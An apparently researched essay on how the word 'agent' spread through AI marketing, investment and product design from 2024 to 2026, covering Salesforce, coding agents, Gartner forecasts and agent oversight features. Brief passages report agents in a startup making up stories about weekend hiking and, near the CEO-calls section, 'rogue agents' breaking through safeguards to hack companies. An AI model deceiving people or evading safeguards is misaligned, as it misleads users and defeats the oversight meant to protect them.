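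Salesforce (2024) unveiled Agentforce a week later, on September 12, and gave the two sales agents the Agentforce name. Benioff said he wanted to "empower one billion agents" by the end of 2025. The company contrasted the new agents with "now-outdated copilots and chatbots", which it said relied on human requests and struggled with multi-step tasks. The new products included its own copilot, listed as "Agentforce (formerly Einstein Copilot)". Salesforce said it had upgraded the copilot to an agent that could now retrieve data, reason, build a plan and take action, although in February it had advertised the copilot as having all of these abilities.

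Some of Salesforce's software was new, including the Atlas Reasoning Engine, which rewrites a request to make it clearer, fetches relevant data, drafts a plan and then revises it. The announcement doesn't compare Atlas with the earlier engine, though Atlas may well have worked better. Salesforce also said that some components would not arrive until February 2025, about four months after Agentforce went on sale.

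A clearer difference was that some of the new agents worked without an employee prompting them. Einstein Copilot responded to requests from employees, while the service agent talked directly to a company's customers at any hour and handed over to a person when necessary. Wiley, a publisher, reported that its first agent resolved over 40% more cases than its old chatbot during the back-to-school season. This suggests that the service agent improved on an older kind of chatbot, but it does not show whether Agentforce did anything that Einstein Copilot could not have done if Salesforce had let companies' customers use it.

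Salesforce's executives played down the novelty when they briefed reporters, because they wanted customers to find the change easy. According to No Jitter's *Salesforce Debuts Einstein Successor Agentforce*, Benioff said there was "nothing new to install". Clara Shih, who ran Salesforce AI, listed five things that define an agent: a role, data, permitted actions, guardrails, and a channel such as email or chat. She said customers already had all of them. Shih also said "you don't want the agent making up their own actions", so a person assigned the actions, which were often automations the customer had been running for years.

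Shih also described how cautious companies in regulated industries were making the switch. They often started with an employee checking the AI's work, and once the results were good, the same workflows would "graduate" to an agent that served customers directly. For these companies, turning a copilot into an agent was largely a decision to trust the software enough to stop checking each step, which carried real risks.

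Salesforce renamed the copilot itself on users' screens in January 2025. A consultant's summary of the release note, *Einstein Copilot for Salesforce is Now Agentforce*, reports that the name changed "with no changes in functionality". Fisher (2025), in *Salesforce Bids Farewell to Einstein Copilot, Now It’s Just Another Agent*, found the same, apart from small adjustments to permissions, menus and help pages. This shows that Salesforce could replace "copilot" with "agent" without changing what the software did. It does not prove that the product had stayed the same since February 2024, because Salesforce could have improved it before the renaming.

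Fisher suggests a competitive motive as well. Microsoft sells an assistant called Copilot, and Benioff had spent the previous four months attacking it. He called it "just repackaged ChatGPT" and compared it to Clippy, the animated paperclip that annoyed users of Microsoft Office in the 1990s. Continuing to sell his own Einstein Copilot would have been awkward. In February 2024 he had praised it as the only copilot that truly understood a company's customer relationships.

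In its February 2024 announcement, Salesforce used "agent" for people, as when a "customer service agent" asks the copilot to close a case. In its September announcement, it used "agents" for the software and called Wiley's staff "human agents". Chris von Csefalvay, who had helped to promote the idea of agentic AI since late 2023, came to regret the word, partly because he wondered whether it had made people in such jobs look replaceable (*What I talk about when I talk about agentic AI*, 2025).

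Salesforce also changed its pricing. Customers had bought Einstein Copilot as part of a software subscription, while Agentforce started at $2 per conversation. *Is Claudeforce Enough?* (Martin, 2026) reports that Salesforce introduced a system of credits in May 2025 and pay-as-you-go and prepaid plans that August. For one help agent, it later began charging only when the agent resolves the customer's problem, with no charge if the customer asks for a human. Software that talks to a company's customers has no employee to buy a license for, so Salesforce would have needed another way to charge for it whatever it was called, and the word "agent" may not explain the shift toward paying for work done.

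### The name spreads and retreats

Salesforce announced Agentforce 2.0 in December 2024, an interim version the following March and Agentforce 3 in June 2025. These releases added prebuilt skills, connections to other systems, and a control panel for monitoring agents. In October 2025 the company announced Agentforce 360 and extended the Agentforce name to products that had existed for years. Service Cloud, its customer service software, became Agentforce Service, as CX Today's *Dreamforce 2025* reported, and Sales Cloud became Agentforce Sales.

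In December 2025, Benioff said he might rename the whole company, according to Business Insider's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says he might rename the company 'Agentforce'*. He explained that customers in recent focus groups had preferred talking about AI agents to talking about the cloud. Gizmodo compared the idea to Facebook's decision to become Meta. By then, Meta was already backing away from the virtual world it was named after.

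The focus groups are unusually direct evidence of a label effect, because the person who made the decision gave the word's appeal as his reason. But they establish an effect only on names. Salesforce also renames things so often that users joke about it. Martin cites a tracking website that lists eight name changes for one product, CRM Analytics, since 2010.

In September 2026 Salesforce changed the name of Agentforce Sales back to Sales Cloud. Dina (2026), in *Salesforce drops ‘Agentforce’ from product names*, checked the company's website and found Agentforce Sales lower on the page, listed as a feature. Salesforce was still promoting agents, which the same page promised would "handle the grind" while people closed deals, and Dina puts growth in Agentforce revenue at more than 240%. The company had evidently decided that customers looking for sales software should be able to find it under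 the name they knew.

### Agents that use a screen

While Salesforce was giving its agents lists of approved actions, the companies that make the models were trying something more general. On October 22, 2024, Anthropic released a public test of "computer use" for developers. A program sends the Claude model a screenshot, Claude replies with a place to click or some text to type, and the next screenshot shows what happened. This is the same loop as in the meeting example, with a whole computer as the tool. Developers do not have to build a separate connection to every service, and this approach avoids the trouble that 1990s agents had with ordinary web pages.

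Anthropic presented computer use as an ability of its model rather than as an agent. It warned that the feature was experimental and often made mistakes, and advised developers to begin with low-risk tasks.

Google used the word more boldly, announcing Gemini 2.0 on December 11, 2024 as a model for the "agentic era". Most people got a faster chatbot that day, and subscribers also got Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a report. The products that best fit the "agentic" label were still prototypes, available only to small groups of testers. They included Project Mariner, which operated a web browser, and Jules, which worked on code.

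OpenAI followed on January 23, 2025, with Operator, which used its own browser for tasks such as filling in forms and ordering groceries. It was a research preview for U.S. users on the $200-a-month plan. Users had to take over to enter passwords or payment details, and to approve important steps such as placing an order. OpenAI introduced Operator as one of its first agents, so the company evidently did not count GPTs, which some readers had taken for agents 14 months earlier.

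ChatGPT agent, released on July 17, 2025, combined Operator's browser with the web research of OpenAI's deep research and added a command line. It was also available on cheaper plans. One of OpenAI's suggested tasks was to plan a Japanese breakfast for four and buy the ingredients, which is similar to the cheesecake errand in the company's 2023 white paper. Following one of the white paper's suggestions, the product asked for permission before taking actions with real consequences.

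Except in Google's announcement, the companies that make models mostly began calling their products "agents" after the software could do more without supervision. OpenAI avoided the word for GPTs in 2023, when they could do little unsupervised, and used it once a model could navigate a website.

### Claude Code and Codex

Coding tools make a useful contrast with Salesforce, because their abilities changed a great deal while their names hardly changed at all.

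OpenAI first used the name Codex in 2021, for a model that turned plain English into computer code. It powered the original GitHub Copilot, which suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed. GitHub called Copilot an "AI pair programmer" rather than an agent, and the programmer accepted or rejected each suggestion.

In April 2025 OpenAI reused the name Codex for a program that ran on the programmer's own computer, which it called a coding agent. On May 16 it launched a cloud version, which it called a software engineering agent. Unlike the 2021 model, the cloud version could edit files and run tests, working for up to about half an hour before presenting the result for review. A user could give it several tasks at once, and it worked on each in a separate copy of the user's code. OpenAI had trained the underlying model by reinforcement learning on programming tasks so that it would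 keep running the tests until they passed.

Anthropic released Claude Code as a limited preview on February 24, 2025, calling it a command-line tool for "agentic coding". It could search a codebase, edit files, run tests and submit the changes. Anthropic reported that in early trials it completed some tasks in one attempt that would take a person 45 minutes or more. In September 2025, the company renamed the Claude Code SDK, a kit for building on the same software, to the Claude Agent SDK because developers were using it for work other than programming.

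By late 2026 the strongest coding agents often finish work that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. The label probably caused little of this progress. Programs can be tested automatically, which gives developers a clear signal for training models and lets the models check their own work, whatever the products are called. GitHub also built the agent loop without giving up the name "Copilot", adding an "agent mode" to the existing product in February 2025.

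The word "agent" may have had a smaller effect by drawing companies' attention to what coding tools and browser tools had in common. Companies that saw them as one category would naturally reuse the same software for both, as Anthropic did with its kit. But Anthropic's reason was that customers were already doing so.

### The category at its height, and two doubts

By the end of 2025, Amazon's cloud computing division had appointed a vice-president of Agentic AI, Swami Sivasubramanian, according to the Jamaica Gleaner story. The story also reported that Google searches for "agentic" had risen from near obscurity to a peak that autumn. A senior post is better evidence than a slogan that the label had an effect, because creating one changes who reports to whom. But Amazon would presumably have put someone in charge of this technology under another title. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist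 who has worked on AI assistants for decades, complained that companies were using "agentic" for any action a computer might take, "including just looking things up on the web".

Von Csefalvay attributes the speed of this shift to conditions in late 2023. By his account, the first excitement about language models was fading, companies that had put a thin layer of software over someone else's model were losing their advantage, and clever prompts were reaching their limits. Agentic AI gave the industry something new to offer. He thinks it succeeded too quickly, because simple systems that a person could draw as boxes and arrows were profitable enough to discourage anything more ambitious.

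Two well-known figures seemed to be losing enthusiasm for agents just as use of the word peaked. Kaur recounts that in late 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told staff in a memo that the company would put less emphasis on developing agents and concentrate on ChatGPT. Other press reports at the time listed shopping agents, health agents and advertising among the projects OpenAI was delaying while it improved ChatGPT in the face of competition from Google.

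A year later, the memo looks like a decision about what to do first. OpenAI now has autonomous agents called Dots, and a new link between ChatGPT and Salesforce serves both the chatbot and the agents (Wheatley, 2026, *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*). A choice between ChatGPT and agents therefore no longer describes OpenAI's products very well. The memo is still useful evidence that the popularity of the word "agent" was not enough to protect every project that carried it when OpenAI's main product was under pressure in 2025.

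The other doubter was Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who had since left. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that agents were "cognitively lacking" and that "it's just not working". He expected the problems to take "about a decade" to solve. He compared agents with a human employee or intern and found that they lacked, among other things, a lasting memory of what people had told them and skill at using a computer. Von Csefalvay called part of this criticism unfair, arguing that operating a browser is a separate problem and that an agent doesn't have to be able to do it. That is true of the definition, but someone who wants an agent to book a trip needs one that can use the airline's website.

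Karpathy's claim that agents are "just not working" quickly went out of date in programming, where companies now rely on them for long tasks. His forecast of "about a decade" is harder to judge, because he made it in 2025 and was talking about everything an employee does. Kaur gives an example of what Karpathy had in mind. The journalist Evan Ratliff founded a startup staffed by AI agents, which pretended to have spent their weekends hiking. He joked that this sounded like the beginnings of a company retreat, and when he came back the agents had exchanged more than a hundred messages planning one. Progress since the interview has been faster than Karpathy's forecast suggested, but good results on well-defined programming tasks do not show whether agents can do the rest of a job.

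### What is on sale in late 2026

Companies now use the word "agent" more in product descriptions than in product names. Wheatley reports that Benioff credited "agentic applications" for Salesforce's results in December 2026, but the company's newest brands are Claudeforce, AIforce and ChatGPTforce. OpenAI calls its agents Dots, and Microsoft still calls its assistant Copilot.

In 2024 Salesforce wanted customers to build agents inside its own software. In August 2026 it announced AIforce, which opens a company's data and workflows to "any agent", including those made by other firms (Salesforce, 2026). Under the Claudeforce partnership, a salesperson can ask Anthropic's Claude to update sales records without opening Salesforce. *Salesforce Dreamforce 2026* (Millward, 2026) connects the strategy to a fear that people will do their work in chatbots and no longer need programs like Salesforce.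 Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff responds that the AI tools still need the data.

Both links to outside chatbots are called plugins, a term OpenAI had moved away from in 2023. The Claude plugin comes with 37 ready-made sales skills. The ChatGPT plugin will let people plan client meetings and update their sales records by voice. Desiree Motamedi, a Salesforce marketing executive, said that because such links keep each customer's existing permissions and controls, they allow a move from "having a conversation to actually getting business done". Salesforce had made much the same claim in 2024 about replacing copilots with agents. It has since connected its software to Microsoft's Copilot as well.

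## Did investors and buyers respond to the word?

Buyers responded quickly. In January 2025, four months after Salesforce unveiled Agentforce, the research firm Gartner polled people on how much their organizations had invested in "agentic AI", and about three fifths reported some investment. It is harder to tell whether investors responded to the word. Startups sold as agent companies raised billions of dollars, but the firms that track this money disagree about which startups to count, and some of the largest sums went to companies whose coding tools were already earning a lot.

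### Gartner names a trend

Gartner sells research and advice to companies that buy technology, and each October it publishes a list of ten "strategic technology trends" for the coming year. Gartner (2024) put agentic AI first on the list it published on October 21, 2024, although it did not describe the order as a ranking. It defined agentic systems as ones that "autonomously plan and take actions to meet user-defined goals" and predicted that they would make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions by 2028, up from none in 2024. The previous year's list (Gartner, 2023) did not include agentic AI. Its closest entry was "machine customers", software that buys things on someone's behalf.

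Gartner was following the market. Salesforce had announced Agentforce in September, and that month CB Insights (2024), which sells data on startups, told its newsletter readers that young companies were rushing to build agents for businesses. But Gartner's clients include the people who set technology budgets, and technology vendors repeated its message. IBM's *Top Strategic Technology Trends for 2025*, for example, is a web page that offers prospective customers a copy of Gartner's report on agentic AI. A buyer who heard about the trend from both Gartner and IBM could easily have mistaken one opinion for two independent ones.

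By early 2026, would-be founders shared this enthusiasm. Kaur reports that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, told a World Economic Forum panel in Davos that making money was easy: "Found an agentic AI company."

### Counting mentions

IoT Analytics, a German market research firm, searches transcripts of the calls in which companies listed in the United States discuss their quarterly results with investors, and publishes the share that mention a given term. At the end of 2024, mentions of agentic AI rose significantly while discussion of AI as a whole declined, according to IoT Business News' *What CEOs talked about in Q4 2024* (2024). A year later, "agentic AI" came up in 5% of calls and "AI agent" in 4.8%, compared with 47% for AI in general (IoT Analytics' *What CEOs talked about in Q4 2025* (2025)). By the first quarter of 2026, the two agent terms had each passed 6% (IoT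 Analytics' *What CEOs talked about in Q1 2026* (2026)).

So even after more than a year of intense marketing, most executives didn't use either term on a call. A mention also doesn't mean that a company bought agents or is enthusiastic about them, so mentions can keep rising while enthusiasm falls. In early 2026 an executive at Caterpillar, which makes construction machinery, described agents the company was building to keep track of customers' machines. The chief executive of Palo Alto Networks mentioned agents as a danger that his company's security products could guard against. By the third quarter, according to IoT Analytics' *The CEO digital agenda*, executives were discussing "rogue agents" after reports that some had broken through safeguards and hacked companies.

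Other counts show faster growth because they cover sellers. Plushcap's *AI Agents* tracks five phrases, including "AI agent" and "agentic AI", on technology companies' blogs. It found 456 mentions in 2023, 4,180 in 2024 and 26,739 in 2025. The number of companies using the phrases roughly doubled in 2025, so most of that year's increase came from more mentions per company. Google searches for "agentic" peaked in autumn 2025, which at least suggests that people outside the industry were looking the word up.

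### Which startups count as agent companies?

Venture capital should be better evidence, since investors lose money if they are wrong, but the total varies several-fold depending on which startups are counted.

PitchBook, a company that tracks private investment, counted 156 deals for "LLM agent" (large language model agent) startups over the 12 months to about September 2024. Garfinkle (2024), in *For AI agent startups, deal count is up 81.4% year over year*, reported that these deals were worth $8.2 billion, 27% less than the year before, despite the much larger number of deals. The category included OpenAI and Cohere, which build general-purpose language models, so the total depended heavily on when a few very large companies raised money. The average deal works out to more than $50 million, while the median was about $3 million.

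Ten months later, Axios (2025) reported new PitchBook figures showing that "AI agent startups" had raised almost $2 billion in the first half of 2025, nearly as much as in all of 2024. The category must be different from the earlier one, for which PitchBook counted $8.2 billion over a period that fell mostly in 2024. Someone who compared the two headlines without checking the definitions would conclude that investment had collapsed, when both articles described a boom.

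CB Insights' *AI Agent Bible* (2025) reports that agent startups raised $3.8 billion in 2024, nearly triple the 2023 total. It defines an agent as a system built on a language model that performs tasks independently for a user by reasoning, planning, remembering and using tools. CB Insights also mapped more than 170 agent startups. To be included, a private company needed recent funding or a high enough score on CB Insights' own measure of business health, and companies that make general-purpose models were excluded. These criteria don't test whether the model chooses the next step. CB Insights acknowledges that most agents on the market work within "structured workflows", and it counts acquisitions of agents and copilots together.

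| Source of the count | Period | Total raised | Companies included |
|---|---|---|---|
| PitchBook, in Garfinkle | 12 months to about Sep 2024 | $8.2 billion | "LLM agents", including OpenAI and Cohere |
| PitchBook, in Axios | first half of 2025 | almost $2 billion | "AI agent startups" |
| CB Insights | 2024 | $3.8 billion | startups building agents based on language models |
| New Market Pitch | 2024 | about $1.5 billion | agentic AI companies with disclosed share sales |
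| New Market Pitch | 2025 | about $2.9 billion | the same |
| AIM Research | 2025, as of November | about $2.3 billion | "agentic AI startups" |

New Market Pitch, which published *What are the fundraising trends in the agentic AI market?*, sells slide decks about markets, so its figures deserve less weight. Still, they show the same trend as CB Insights' figures, and the 2025 total is not far from AIM Research's (2025).

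Another list shows how broad the category can be. *Up-and-Coming Startups*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that more than a fifth of the 100 AI startups CB Insights selected in 2025 build or support agents. The article's two examples, Apptronik and 1X, make humanoid robots.

Under any of the narrower definitions, agent startups received a small share of AI investment. S&P Global (2025) counted $110 billion of venture investment in the AI industry in the first three quarters of 2025. Anthropic alone raised $13 billion in September, several times the narrower totals for all agent startups that year. Most of these counts class Anthropic as a model company, even though it sells a coding agent, Claude Code.

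### Gartner's warning

On June 25, 2025, eight months after putting agentic AI at the top of its list, Gartner (2025) predicted that companies would cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. Anushree Verma, a Gartner analyst, said most projects were early experiments "mostly driven by hype". Gartner also accused many sellers of "agent washing", which it defined as rebranding existing assistants, chatbots and office automation "without substantial agentic capabilities".

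The release contains three numbers that people often repeat together, though they are very different kinds of evidence.

The most concrete evidence is a January 2025 Gartner poll of 3,412 webinar attendees about their organizations' investments in agentic AI. In the poll, 19% reported significant investments, 42% conservative ones and 8% none, while the other 31% were waiting or unsure. People who attend a Gartner webinar are probably more interested in new technology than most. Respondents also had to decide for themselves what counted as "significant" or as agentic AI, so someone whose company had paid for a renamed copilot might reasonably have reported an investment.

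Gartner's estimate that "only about 130" of the thousands of agentic AI vendors were real is weaker. The release doesn't name the 130 or explain how Gartner told them from the others. The share is also unclear, since 130 is 6.5% of 2,000 vendors but less than 3% of 5,000. Agency is a matter of degree, so the count depends on the threshold Gartner chose, and a slightly lower one might have produced several hundred.

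The 40% figure is a forecast, and it has no baseline. Companies cancel ordinary software projects too, and a sensible company should be willing to abandon an early experiment. To tell whether agents were doing unusually badly, we would need the cancellation rate for comparable projects that did not involve them.

Gartner's enthusiasm and its doubts about agents could both give buyers a reason to pay for its advice. The June release directs clients to a report on how to avoid failure with agentic AI, and calls the technology "a leap forward". Two months later, Gartner (2025) told executives at software companies that they had three to six months to set a strategy for agents or risk falling behind.

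In the August release, Gartner also forecast that 40% of business software applications would include "task-specific AI agents" by the end of 2026. This was bolder than its June forecast that 33% would include agentic AI by 2028. The two categories may differ, but Gartner did not explain how they relate.

### How the forecast stands in late 2026

The cancellation forecast covers another year, and part of the argument for it has weakened. Verma said in 2025 that models weren't mature enough to pursue complex business goals on their own, but this is no longer true for programming. Cost and risk controls could still stop many projects.

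Salesforce (2026) reports that organizations using its software nearly tripled their number of active agents over its last fiscal year. The figure comes from a seller describing its own customers. It doesn't contradict Gartner, because companies can cancel many projects while expanding the ones that worked.

In May 2026 Gartner (2026) warned again about agent washing, this time only in supply chain planning software. It was more specific about what sellers were relabeling, but did not revisit the 40% forecast. Jan Snoeckx, a Gartner analyst, said most "agentic" features in these products interpreted questions, made recommendations or held a conversation. They made the software more pleasant to use but did little to change how companies made decisions. A fully autonomous planning system would have to generate several plans, choose the best and carry it out without a person. Snoeckx said any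 vendor promising this before 2027 was overstating what was possible.

Gartner also warned that a label can cost a buyer money after the purchase. A company that buys relabeled automation may be locked into it for years, when it could have waited for a better product. Gartner suggested starting with frequent, low-risk tasks, such as forecasting demand for products that sell steadily.

### Can a name alone move money?

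Investors apparently did respond to a word in company names during the Internet boom of the late 1990s. *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau, 2001) studied companies that switched to Internet-style "dotcom" names. It used an event study, which compares a share's actual return around an announcement with its expected return. The difference is called the "abnormal return", so a share that rises 80% when 6% was expected has an abnormal return of 74 percentage points.

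Cooper and colleagues found an average abnormal return of about 74% over the ten days around a name change. Share prices did not fall back afterwards. The gain was similar whether a company did most of its business on the Internet or almost none. This is the most important result for judging a label effect, because if investors had been responding to better technology, the companies that had it should have gained more.

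Other explanations are still possible, because companies chose when to change their names and some may have done so when they had other good news. But later studies, which Rau summarizes on his website, make a purely technological explanation harder to believe. After Internet shares crashed in 2000, companies that *removed* "dotcom" from their names had abnormal returns of about 64% over the sixty days around the announcement. Mutual funds that changed their names to match a fashionable investment style, or to drop an unfashionable one, took in about 30% more money than expected over the following year, though their performance did not improve.

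The nearest equivalent for AI dates from 2019, before the current boom. The London investment firm MMC Ventures reviewed 2,830 European companies classified as AI startups and found no evidence that AI was important to the product in about 40% of them. It also reported that startups with the AI label raised 15% to 50% more in a funding round than other software companies. That comparison is much weaker evidence than an event study because the two groups may have differed in other ways. In some cases, outside databases had applied the label, not the companies themselves.

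Mentioning AI has not reliably helped share prices. John Butters, an analyst at the data company FactSet, counts how many companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, mention AI on their earnings calls. *More Than 65% of S&P 500 Earnings Calls for Q4 Cited “AI”* (Butters, 2026) reported that companies that mentioned it had gained 1.5%, compared with 5.6% for those that did not. Three months later, *Highest Number of S&P 500 Earnings Calls Citing “AI”* (Butters, 2026) reported the reverse, with gains of 12.7% for companies that mentioned AI and 2.6% for those that did not. Because two thirds of the index mentions AI, investors can no longer learn much about a company from its use of the word.

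There are reasons to expect a smaller effect for agents than for dotcoms. Most agent startups are private, and a venture capitalist can meet the founders, try the product and read the accounts before investing. Many people who bought dotcom shares in 1999 knew little about the companies beyond their names. Salesforce's decision to remove "Agentforce" from the names of some products in 2026 resembles the dotcom removals, but too many other things affect its share price for this one case to be a useful test.

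### When a false claim breaks the law

Agent washing is often legal, because no law specifies how much a product must do before a company can call it an agent. American authorities have instead acted against specific false statements about what software does.

In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission announced penalties totaling $400,000 against two investment firms, Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia had told clients that its AI used their spending and social media data to help choose investments, when it did not. Both firms settled without admitting or denying the findings. That September the Federal Trade Commission announced five cases involving AI. One was against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000.

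The case closest to agents is Nate, a shopping app that was supposed to complete purchases on any online store with one tap. In April 2025, federal prosecutors charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with defrauding investors who had put in more than $40 million. The prosecutors alleged that workers in the Philippines and elsewhere made the purchases by hand, and that the true automation rate was effectively zero. Nate raised most of this money in 2021, before "AI agent" was a fashionable product name, so investors were evidently willing to fund software that would run errands whatever it was called.

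In August 2025 the Federal Trade Commission sued Air AI, which sold software that conducts sales and customer service calls, over its claims about how much buyers could earn and whether they could get refunds. Cases like this may discourage sellers from promising particular results, but they give a company much less reason to avoid calling an old chatbot "agentic".

### Were investors paying for revenue instead?

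Some of the money probably had little to do with the label, because a few agent products were earning a great deal. But in 2024, investors were paying for what they expected agents to become. Cognition reached a $2 billion valuation that April, when Devin still had a waiting list. In September, CB Insights judged that 93% of companies making agents for businesses were still in the early stages of building or deploying them.

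Agent companies were earning much more revenue by late 2025. CB Insights (2025) reported that some had more than $100 million in revenue, and that half of the 20 highest-earning agent startups it tracked were less than three years old. Coding and customer service were the strongest markets, which CB Insights attributed to clearly defined work and results that are easy to test.

The largest deals fit this explanation well. When Anthropic announced its $13 billion round in September 2025, it said Claude Code's annualized revenue was over $500 million. In November Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, raised $2.3 billion and said its annualized revenue had passed $1 billion. That round alone was as large as AIM Research's total for all agentic startups that year. Anysphere sold Cursor as a code editor, so the word "agent" is unlikely to have been the main attraction.

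High revenue did not always mean high profit. CB Insights estimated that models which reason at length before answering produce about 20 times as much text, and coding companies have to pay for that text. The firm expected this to squeeze profits at other kinds of agent companies too, and to push weaker ones to sell themselves.

Revenue explains buyers' behavior less well, because many of them committed to agents as a category before choosing a product. In June 2025, 82% of organizations surveyed by CB Insights said they would be using agents for customer support within a year. S&P Global (2025) found that 58% of organizations were "actively seeking opportunities" to use agents. These buyers started with the category and then looked for a use, whereas a company that needs faster refunds would normally look for software that processes refunds. Verma had this kind of buyer in mind when she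 said that many supposedly agentic projects "don't require agentic implementations".

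## Are products sold as agents built differently?

Some products sold as agents are built differently. A coding agent such as Claude Code can choose its own next step many times in a row. But companies also use "agent" for software in which a programmer has fixed most of the steps, and in 2025 this was the more common design among deployed agents whose developers talked to researchers. Most agent products run on one of the same few rented language models, so they differ mainly in the software around the model.

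### Workflows and agents

*Building effective agents*, a December 2024 Anthropic guide by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, distinguishes fixed workflows from agents that choose their own next step, as described earlier. It calls both "agentic systems". Some of Anthropic's customers had been using "agent" only for fully autonomous systems, while others used it for fixed sequences. In a blog post also titled *Building effective agents*, Willison praised the guide for choosing a definition and keeping to it. His main complaint about the word "agent" was that most people who use it assume everyone else means the same thing.

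Schluntz and Zhang describe five kinds of workflow:

- Chaining: each call to the model works on the output of the previous one. For example, one call writes an outline, the program checks it, and another call writes the document.
- Routing: the model classifies a request, and the program sends it to the matching process, such as refunds or technical support.
- Parallelization: several calls run at once, either on different parts of a task or on the same task so that the program can compare the answers.
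- Orchestrator and workers: one model divides up the task, hands the parts to other models and combines their results.
- Evaluator and optimizer: one model writes a draft and another criticizes it, over several rounds.

The orchestrator design comes close to being an agent, because the model decides what the subtasks are and how many. Routing is much less like one. A support product that sorts requests and then runs a fixed refund script contains no agent by Anthropic's definition, though Anthropic would still call it agentic.

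Schluntz and Zhang advised developers to choose the simplest design that works, which is often a single call to the model with relevant documents and examples. Agents cost more and take longer, and their errors can compound. They make sense for tasks where nobody can predict how many steps will be needed, such as fixing a bug that might require changes to two files or twenty.

The loop is usually simple to program, and much of the work goes into the tools. When Anthropic built an agent to fix software bugs, its engineers spent more time on the tools than on the overall instructions. After the model moved to another folder, it kept giving the wrong location for files. The engineers stopped these mistakes by changing the tool to accept only a file's full path.

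### What surrounds the model

An agent acts directly, so it may already have deleted a file by the time anyone notices a mistake. A programmer can read through the paths a fixed workflow might take before it runs, but not the paths an agent might take, because the model picks them as it goes. Developers therefore need controls that work while the agent is running.

Permissions limit what an agent can do, and approval prompts make it wait for a person before taking some of the permitted actions. Permission rules can be much looser than they look. For example, a Claude Code user tired of approving Python programs can allow all of them, but a Python program can delete files or send data over the Internet. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by June 2026 almost half of the people using the command-line version had written their own rules for what it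 could run, and many of these rules allowed almost anything in practice.

An isolated environment, often called a sandbox, limits the damage from actions that the permissions allow. OpenAI's Codex, for example, works in a separate copy of the user's code, which the user can throw away if the agent ruins it.

Memory is a problem on long tasks because they produce a lot of text, and a model can take in only so much at once. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at work. One said that after half an hour or an hour an agent "starts doing random things". Another had seen an agent make an important technical decision and then, hours later, forget it and make a different one. Developers therefore keep standing instructions and plans in files that the agent reads at the start of a task or returns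 to later.

Logs of tool calls let people see what an agent did, and a stop button or a limit on steps can end a run that has gone wrong. Undo is harder to provide. Programmers keep old versions of their code, so they can reverse most of an agent's edits, but they can't take back an email it has sent. Because some actions can't be undone, Claude Code's automatic safety check takes account of any unsaved changes before allowing a command that might discard them.

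### Thirty products on paper

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, collected what companies had published about such features. They used language models to search for candidates and found 95, which they cut to 30. Each of the 30 had to meet four criteria for agency:

- autonomy: it can make consequential decisions without continuous input from the user
- goal complexity: it can break a broad goal into parts, which in practice meant making at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions
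- environmental interaction: it can choose tools and use them to change things, as well as hold a conversation
- generality: it can handle vague instructions and adapt to new tasks

A product also had to be prominent, because of either public interest or its developer's size or standing. It had to be publicly available, usable without programming skills and suitable for general work. Claude Code qualified because people can use code to do many other kinds of work, but GitHub Copilot did not qualify.

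The other 65 products may still have been real agents. An agent could be left off the list because few people had heard of it or because it only analyzed legal documents. The Index includes only products that passed its agency test, so it can't show how many products sold as agents deserve the name. Salesforce's Agentforce passed, which is some evidence that by the end of 2025 it was more than a renamed assistant.

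Staufer and colleagues rated autonomy on a scale of five levels, each named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The scale runs from level 1, where the user directs the work and makes the decisions, to level 5, where the user can only watch.

| Type of product | Number | Examples | Typical autonomy | Safety fields with no public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
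| Chat with tools | 12 | ChatGPT agent, Claude Code, Manus | levels 1–3 | 44% |
| Browser | 5 | Perplexity's Comet, ChatGPT Atlas | levels 4–5 | 60% |
| Business workflow | 13 | Microsoft Copilot Studio, Agentforce | levels 1–2 in setup, 3–5 in use | 66% |

A single product can span several levels. ChatGPT agent ranged from 2 to 4, partly because it asked for approval before steps such as paying at a checkout. Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, ranged from 4 to 5 because the user could not easily step in during a task.

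In most of the business products, an employee draws a flowchart and lets a model act at some of the steps. Much of this is a workflow by Anthropic's definition. But an incoming email or a change in a database can start it, and it may then run to the end with nobody involved. Breeze, from the marketing software company HubSpot, reaches level 5 this way, although by default a person must approve its actions.

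A product can have a lot of autonomy without letting the model choose much. The reverse is also possible. Claude Code chose its own steps, but its default settings made it ask permission for each action. Advertisements for agents often treat autonomy and the model's freedom to choose its steps as the same thing, but they call for different precautions. A company can inspect the flowchart of an unattended workflow, but if an agent plans for itself, the company has to control what the agent can access.

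Almost all 30 products ran on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. Only those three companies and some Chinese developers used their own models. A price rise, an outage or a fault in one model could therefore affect many products at once, though nine of the business products let customers choose among several companies' models. Testing these three model families reveals something about nearly the whole market, but little about how each product's tools and permissions behave.

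Public documents described a way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 products. Four others could work unattended but had no documented stop control. On some business platforms, customers could stop all their agents at once but not individual ones. Ten products showed users a detailed record of the agent's actions and reasoning. Nine had a documented sandbox or similar isolation.

### What companies disclosed about safety

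Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information about each of 30 products, such as guardrails, test results and known incidents. They found nothing public for 135 of the 240 fields. Claude Code was the only product with public information of all eight kinds. Manus and the agent from the Chinese company Moonshot AI each had only one kind.

Only four products had a system card that covered the agent itself: ChatGPT agent, Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (Staufer and colleagues count only two in one passage, ChatGPT agent and Gemini, but four everywhere else.) A safety test of the underlying model does not replace such a card, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in a chat might still cause harm when it has a browser, a password and many steps in which to act.

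Staufer and colleagues found no public internal safety results for 25 of the products and no information about outside testing for 23. Nine had published scores on tests of ability. Of the 13 products with the highest levels of autonomy, only four disclosed any safety tests of the agent, according to the website of *The AI Agent Index*.

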